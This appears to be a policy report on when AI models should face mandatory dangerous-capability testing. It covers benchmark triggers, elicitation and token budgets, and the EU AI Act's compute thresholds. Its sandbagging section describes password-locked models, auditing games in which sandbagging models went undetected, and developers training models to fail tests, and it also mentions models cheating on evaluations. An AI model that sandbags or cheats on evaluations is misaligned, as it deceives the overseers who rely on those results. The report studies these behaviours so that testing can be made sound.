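Many safety benchmarks are also weak triggers because they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A developer can train a model to refuse without removing the underlying skill, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A good score therefore reflects the current safeguards more than what the model could do without them. An ability score measured with safeguards switched off is more informative for deciding whether to require testing.

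### Saturation, leaks and gaming

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the ceiling, and reviewing the whole set every six months. Their own proposal shows why regular review is needed. They included HumanEval but thought it might already be saturated by May 2025. They used GPT-4o as their example threshold in February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic.

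Saturation harms relative definitions more than absolute thresholds. A relative definition has to rank the best models, so it fails when they all score 99%. An absolute threshold, such as 50% on a hacking test, still works because those models all score above it. But if the test was too easy to begin with, the threshold will produce a growing number of false alarms.

Leaked test questions raise a model's score, which can cause a false alarm under an absolute trigger. Under a relative trigger, they can also cause a miss, because inflated top scores raise the threshold for other models. Models whose developers carefully removed test questions from the training data would then look weaker by comparison than they are.

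Gaming is more serious, because a trigger changes what developers want from a test. Companies normally try to score high in order to attract customers, but a company that wants to avoid a testing duty would rather score low. It could train the model to do badly on the benchmark, or run the test with poor prompts and tools. (A model might also hold back its ability without being told to.)

Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch offenders. If the regulator got a much better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's figure would count. The researchers also expect reputation to help, since a low score makes a model look poor. That is plausible for MMLU-Pro, whose scores companies advertise, but not for tests that measure dangerous abilities more directly, such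 as virology or hacking. Moonshot publicised that filtering had lowered its model's hacking score, and few customers will mind if a model is bad at making viruses.

### No warning before a jump

A hard benchmark may show no progress until a model suddenly passes it, as happened with Zero Energy. An index should show progress earlier because it includes easier tests on which older models already differ. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag cases for investigation, not as proof of an acceleration.

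Forecasting from the index is also risky when developers change their methods. A straight line through the results up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results, because reasoning models arrived. The index also estimates difficulty least well for the newest, hardest benchmarks, which matter most for a forecast, because few models have done well on them.

Even with a perfect forecast of general ability, a regulator would not know when a specific skill will appear. The regulator can partly compensate by setting a lower threshold, but this will cause more false alarms.

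### Which figure should a law read?

One model can get many different scores on the same test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much they differ. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with one original and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original without tools, and at least one AI model had got it wrong.

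The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question and calculated several success rates. The strictest requires 16 correct answers in a row, four on each of a question's four versions.

| Model | One try | At least one success in 16 | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
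| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure, which requires a correct answer on all 16 tries. If errors were random, a model that scored 97% on each try would get all 16 right just 61% of the time. The top models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

For most misuse, a law should use the middle column, the chance of at least one success in several attempts. An attacker can often try again, and one success is enough when it is easy to recognise. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts and the trigger is set at 50%. The model's single-attempt score is below the trigger, but its chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts is 76%, well above it. Its chance of succeeding in all four is 0.8%.

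Consistency matters more when each failure has serious consequences. An intruder who triggers an alarm may not get a second attempt, and a failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks. Consistency also matters for accidents, because a model that is wrong 3% of the time is a safety problem for a hospital that relies on it. But a law that used the strict figure to decide which models need dangerous-capability tests would exempt many that succeed often enough to be useful to a criminal. The strict figure does suit tests of safeguards, because a model that refuses a harmful request 99 times and complies once has failed.

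Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which makes sense because their questions are harmless. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. On a test of weapons knowledge, the same rule could hide most of what a model knows.

Scores also depend on the reasoning effort setting. On the strict measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 8.0% with almost no reasoning to 44.7% at high effort, while Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. A regulator therefore can't correct for effort with a standard adjustment. If the law lets developers choose the setting, that choice can determine whether some models reach the threshold.

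These numbers come from questions that the researchers chose because models had failed them, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. They are weak evidence of how often a model would fail at a cyberattack, but any test involves the same choice between the three columns.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would fix the test settings in advance. Developers would ask each question without worked examples, let the model reason step by step, and average three runs on most tests. For agent tasks, they would provide a few basic tools but not the best possible scaffold, because the aim is to compare models rather than measure each one's maximum ability. That setup is adequate for ranking models, but it would understate the risk if used with an absolute threshold for a dangerous skill, since attackers can use better scaffolds.

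### Do high scores mean real danger?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models that do well on biology benchmarks help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The others had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

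The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had picked the models for their results on benchmarks of laboratory protocols, virology and DNA assembly, and had access to them without the usual safety filters. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of this kind.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

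So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled results suggest that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a substantial one.

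Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photo of their work. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

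A trigger set at expert level on these benchmarks would have required testing of the models in the trial. For beginners using mid-2025 models, that looks more like a false alarm than a correct warning. The same conclusion may not hold for trained biologists, who can spot mistakes and ask better questions, or for the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI may or may not help with those steps.

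A laboratory trial gives better evidence of harm than any benchmark, but it is too slow to be a trigger. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Benchmarks are more useful for deciding when such a trial is worth running. A low score, if testers elicited it properly, is fairly good evidence that a model won't help much, but a high score isn't enough to tell whether it will.

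### Secret test sets

Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks and makes gaming harder, since developers can't train a model to fail questions they have never seen. Developers can still train the model to do badly at the whole subject, though this risks damaging skills that customers want. For weapons-related tests, secrecy also keeps dangerous material from spreading.

But developers need public questions to test their own models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues make public availability one of their selection criteria. They would let the regulator add hidden questions to check for cheating. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that Vanschoren describes, also mixes public and private prompts.

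Mistakes in benchmarks are common, and secrecy makes them harder to find. After Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found too hard, they audited the remaining 251 groups and discarded 115, nearly half, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or unsuitable variants. They found this many problems even though the questions were short and had simple answers. If a regulator's secret virology test had a fraction of that error rate, a developer just above the line could have a fair complaint but be unable to prove it. The concern is practical because the US government uses a classified benchmarking process.

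Publishing a representative sample of a test's questions lets a developer estimate where its model will fall. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept 432 private, choosing public questions that ranked models almost exactly as the full set did. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public questions have probably leaked into its training data, and if it does much worse, the developer may have trained it to fail them. A regulator could allow appeals to an independent panel that is permitted to see the private questions. The panel would check the disputed answers and, if necessary, order a new run.

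## Elicitation-based triggers and latent capabilities

A benchmark trigger needs fixed test settings so that regulators can compare models' scores. Under an elicitation trigger, testers keep changing the settings to get the best performance they can from a model. Fuller testing becomes mandatory if the model then shows a dangerous ability or comes within a set margin of it.

To apply such a trigger fairly, a regulator has to specify three things:

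- the ability, as a task and a success rate, such as taking control of a simulated company network in half of all attempts
- the standard of effort, such as 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each, with ordinary hacking tools and no safeguards
- the margin, such as 20 percentage points

If T is the dangerous success rate, m is the margin and s is the success rate that testers reach with the required effort, the duty starts when

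s ≥ T − m

With these figures, a model that took over the network in 6 of its 20 attempts would have to undergo the fuller tests.

### Latent and emergent abilities

PaLM's success on the word-meaning task, where the smaller GPT-3 had done no better than chance, is an example of an emergent ability. Completing "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is an example of a latent one. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped a capable model at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure, although raising the limit changes nothing inside the model. Emergent and latent abilities are hard to tell apart from outside, since somebody might still find a prompt that makes GPT-3 succeed at the word-meaning task.

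*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. The definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, so it is too narrow for a model with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

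The distinction affects when to test. Emergent abilities are a reason to test each new, larger model. Latent abilities can surface a year after a model passed its tests, when somebody builds a better scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better elicitation.

### How testers look for an ability

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft". AISI also considers who might misuse the model, since attackers differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing. Guidelines from METR (2024) cover most of the usual steps:

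1. Remove refusals. A little fine-tuning is usually enough.
2. Supply tools. At a minimum, the model gets a command line and some way to manage tasks too long for it to keep in view at once.
3. Tune the prompts. Testers might explain how the tools work, or remind the model to check its answer if it still has plenty of tokens left.
4. Fine-tune on related tasks. This improves basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. Testers have to keep solutions to the test itself out of the training data, or the model may memorise them.
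5. Raise the token budget. The model gets longer attempts, and often more of them. When an attempt becomes too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary.
6. Stop when the gains flatten.

Testers improve their set-up on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and review the failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy general fix, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. Testers fix the problem and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, the failure counts, provided the testers made a good-faith effort to fix such errors during practice. Other failures involve trade-offs, as when an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step, but telling it to check less could make it perform worse elsewhere. METR had not tested this classification experimentally and described its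 advice as informed guesses.

To decide when to stop, testers need a measure of flatness. One comes from a group at AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, estimated from the last doubling. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 42% with 50 million, g is about 6.6 points, and the testers should continue. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when g is below one point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

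That standard is strict for a small test. AISI runs each of its 71 narrow hacking tasks five times, so two late successes are enough to count the curve as still rising. A flat curve is not conclusive either, because a time limit or a poor scaffold can stop a model from improving.

### How large the elicitation gap is

METR (2024) measured how post-training and better scaffolding affected the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks. In a simple scaffold, the pre-trained model had a success rate of 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised it to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the agent choose among eight possible actions at every step. The rate rose to 38%, but this increase could have been due to chance. With the same model, two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

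Specialised scaffolds did not help much two years later either. METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the data and Codex did so in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

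Larger token budgets made much more difference to hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special technical skill.

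McFadyen and colleagues compared several fields using the same simple scaffold. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers more than once.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
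| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Still, the table helps explain why METR saw so little change. METR started at 8 million tokens, a point where extra tokens improve scores on software tests very little. AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens.

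Feedback also increases the gain from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they were not. An intruder gets this kind of feedback from the target computer, so testers of hacking ability should provide it too.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* objects that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance eventually plateaus. AISI's hacking results also show diminishing returns, but performance may plateau only at very large token counts. All ten models that AISI ran on its narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

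The gap looks larger when AISI expresses it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, the leading models' horizon on narrow hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A low token budget affects the longest tasks most, because a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work.

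AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for one series of results, because without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a trigger based on the capped score would miss models whose abilities appear only with more tokens.

### What successes and failures prove

A model that breaks into a network in a test clearly can do so, but a failure shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed with their tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration.

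Repeating the same test does not rule out a latent capability. After 300 failures in a row, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only with that prompt, scaffold and budget. The model might succeed much more often with a different scaffold.

How far a failure should reassure a regulator depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose they think beforehand that there is a 30% chance that the model has a certain ability. If they would find an existing ability with probability d, the chance that the model has it after an unsuccessful search is

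0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

The chance falls to 4% after a thorough search with d = 0.9, but is still 26% after a hurried one with d = 0.2. Nobody knows the true value of d for a new model, but testers can get some idea of it by trying their methods on a model with a deliberately hidden ability, as METR's guidelines suggest.

Apparent successes also need checking, because a model may have cheated, memorised the solution or got lucky. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. McFadyen and colleagues guard against luck by counting a task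 as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts succeed.

### Sandbagging

A failed test is least informative when the model is sandbagging, or performing below its ability by design. Greenblatt and colleagues compare developers who make their models sandbag to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that leading models already have many of the skills they would need to sandbag on their own, such as behaving differently when they recognise a test and imitating weaker models. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only suppressing it.

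Greenblatt and colleagues created password-locked models to study hidden abilities. They fine-tuned each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of it for tasks with long answers, such as writing code. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning often worked too, as long as the researchers could recognise a good answer. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used.

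Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, made the exercise adversarial. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to work out which models were sandbagging. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, and the one model they were confident about releasing was a sandbagger. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and judged two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

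Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters little for a testing trigger, because a regulator wants to know what the model can do and can use the higher score without knowing why the earlier one was low.

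The type of demonstration matters more. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on one task could also unlock others, even those with a different password. In Taylor and colleagues' game, neither fine-tuning on other tasks nor training the models not to refuse worked. Testers may therefore need a correct example of the dangerous task itself. They can write one for a familiar kind of cyberattack, but perhaps not for something that no human expert knows how to do.

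*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a possible way around this. The method changes a few values inside a model to match those seen during honest behaviour. In eleven password-locked models, it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance. Adjustments derived from school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. However, sandbagging needs a different adjustment depending on whether it was produced by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and testers may not know which was used. They would also need access to the model's internals.

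Detection from a model's internal activity is less advanced. Taylor and colleagues found that probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in that activity, worked better than reading transcripts, but the harmless habits triggered false positives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that such probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

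Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from these models than from models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. They also made both of their sandbagging models from the same original model. Fine-tuning can also fail when a model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, in which case training it to imitate people would make it perform worse.

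### Setting a safety margin

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, so the trigger has to allow for what others might later get the model to do. In METR's (2024) protocol for testing autonomous agents, testers measure the model's time horizon, adjust it for any later elicitation and training, and compare the result with the level considered dangerous.

Suppose hacking becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and testers allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt. By AISI's figures, an attacker who used 50 million tokens would get a horizon about seven times as long, so the trigger must be no higher than 40/7, or 5.7 hours. If the developer will keep improving the model for six months before the next test, the trigger must be lower still. AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing by a factor of 2.4 in six months, which lowers the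 trigger to about 2.4 hours.

Testers who allowed 50 million tokens from the start could leave out the factor of seven and set the trigger at about 16.5 hours. Better elicitation therefore reduces false alarms, because the margin has less uncertainty to cover. But 16.5 hours may still be too high, because AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

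METR has used a margin in practice, much as some companies set warning levels below their capability thresholds. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to let them automate AI research or spread on their own. METR later estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement. By June 2026, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than four times as long.

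A margin also goes out of date when tools improve. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, which was meant to help set such margins, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. A margin based on that result would not have accounted for the longer attempts that later proved useful in hacking.

New models can improve old ones. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, which brought large gains on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. A model that passes its tests today may get a much better scaffold from next year's models, so a margin should have an expiry date.

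### Testing to decide whether to test

The main objection to elicitation triggers is that they are circular. To find out whether a model comes within the margin, somebody has to remove its refusals, build a scaffold and pay for long attempts, which is much of the work of a full evaluation.

One answer is to test in stages, since a first round can cost far less than a full evaluation. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Running 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 at that average, not counting staff. METR, by contrast, designed its full protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

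But a round of testing that uses little compute can easily miss an ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. With the smaller budget, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts all fail. Sixty attempts would reduce this to about 5%. For an attack like The Last Ones, which no model has completed with fewer than 30 million tokens, even thousands of short attempts might all fail.

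Counting partial progress helps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A first round could require fuller tests if a model completes enough steps, or if its score is still rising when the budget runs out. AISI is also developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. AISI says its optstop tool ends test runs once the estimates are precise or stable enough, which leaves more of the budget for uncertain cases.

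The first round should also include some fine-tuning. In Taylor and colleagues' game, prompting alone did not reliably expose the sandbagging models, but fine-tuning on one good demonstration restored their performance, and this takes little compute.

The reply is convincing for hacking, where attempts take few resources and a computer can score them, but weaker for biology. Written questions make an easy first round of testing, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that high scores on them do not establish that a model helps beginners in practice. Even a good first round does not determine which models should take it, so an elicitation trigger works better for models that a simpler rule has already selected.

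### Cost, skill and motive

Costs rise fastest on long tasks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models must rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A leading developer could afford a few hundred runs like that, but a university group could not, and waiting for the results could delay a release.

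A law can specify the number of tokens and attempts, but it is harder to specify the testers' skill. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the ability of the model building the scaffold and the effort it put in mattered more than the software platform it used. METR's experience with GPT-4 suggests that human testers can easily do worse than a simple scaffold by accident. A regulator could ask testers to run their procedure on an older, well-understood model first, as METR recommends. If that model scores well below its known level, the testers' methods are probably at fault.

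Developers also have a reason not to try too hard to elicit a model's capabilities, and nobody outside the company may know what a better effort would have shown. METR warned in 2024 that companies could face intense pressure to design new evaluations that give the desired result. Outside testers are not always fully independent. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

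The EU code's elicitation requirement addresses part of this problem. Under METR's guidelines, testers also personally declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they consider the safety margin sufficient. Another team then tries to beat their result. If that team soon gets a much higher score with the same model and budget, the regulator has evidence that the developer did not try hard enough.

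## What the EU AI Act uses

The EU's AI Act uses compute to select the models whose abilities developers must test. Most of the detail about the tests is in a voluntary code of practice rather than the Act. The code explains how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities.

The duty to test applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable of these models and could affect the whole EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act puts this duty on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

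### Two routes into the category

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model enters the category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

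The legal category therefore depends on capability, and compute is only evidence of it. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. It also says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and benchmarks should supplement it.

As worded, Article 51 also covers a model that matches the best models but was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), until the Commission adds other indicators, a provider must notify it only after crossing the compute threshold or modifying a covered model heavily enough. A developer that reached the frontier with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have to run the tests but not notify the Commission, which might never learn of the model.

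The Commission can designate such a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

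The number of users is a different kind of criterion from compute, benchmarks or elicited ability. When more people use a model, its failures affect more people, but it doesn't get better at designing a weapon. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined this criterion for the Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

Designation works only if officials notice the model. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter doubted that officials would. They wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, had excellent but overstretched staff, and that it was nobody's job to follow developments in frontier AI. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

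### The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under its guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

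The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this lower threshold and another 126 that might exceed it. Their providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but they don't have to test for dangerous capabilities. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

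The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same logic, a model that works only with protein or DNA sequences would fall outside the rules however much compute it used, which is a serious gap if the concern is biological weapons.

The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

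### What compute counts

As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, even if the developer throws much of that data away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines also list several exclusions, and these can make a large difference. Here is an invented example:

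| Use of compute | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data with a larger "teacher" model | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | 3 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Training a reward model to grade answers | 2 × 10²³ | no |
| Safety evaluations | 1 × 10²³ | no |

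The official total is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, but the developer used about six times as much in all. Most of the difference comes from the teacher model. If the developer sells the teacher in the EU, the teacher must meet the same rules. If the developer keeps it in-house, the rules may still apply, because using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. The guidelines don't specify whether producing training data for another model qualifies.

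Some of the exclusions make sense for other reasons. Counting compute spent on safety evaluations or failed experiments would penalise developers for testing or for bad luck. Excluding the teacher model's compute is harder to defend, because distillation is one of the main ways to get a capable model with little compute.

A provider can calculate its total from the model's design, with the formula 6 × N × D, or from its hardware:

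C = N × L × H × U

In this second formula, N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed they reached. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so the developer in the example could report 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Compute used after release also counts. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer later added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model would cross the threshold.

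### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or learning that its model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because providers budget for compute in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate it before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before there is a model to test. In the notice, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

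The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with the same compute as Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and gets similar results. The model is well above the threshold but far behind the best models, so the company has a reasonable case. It must provide evidence, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them, and the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

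A provider can't avoid the category by promising safeguards, such as a model that refuses dangerous requests, because the Commission considers the underlying risk still present. This is sensible, since the tests are partly meant to show whether such safeguards work.

The procedure corrects false alarms, but slowly and one model at a time. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The procedure also gives the provider a reason to make its model look weak. The Commission can reverse its decision if the provider's information is seriously incomplete or misleading, but it would first have to discover the problem, which is hardest when the information is a forecast submitted before training.

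Providers whose models the Commission designates under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers a company that fine-tunes another company's released model to be a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

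Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on cybersecurity material with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is a third of the original 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the company normally takes on no duties as a provider. If it used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would become the provider of the modified model. The Commission would presume that this model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify the Commission and carry out the tests.

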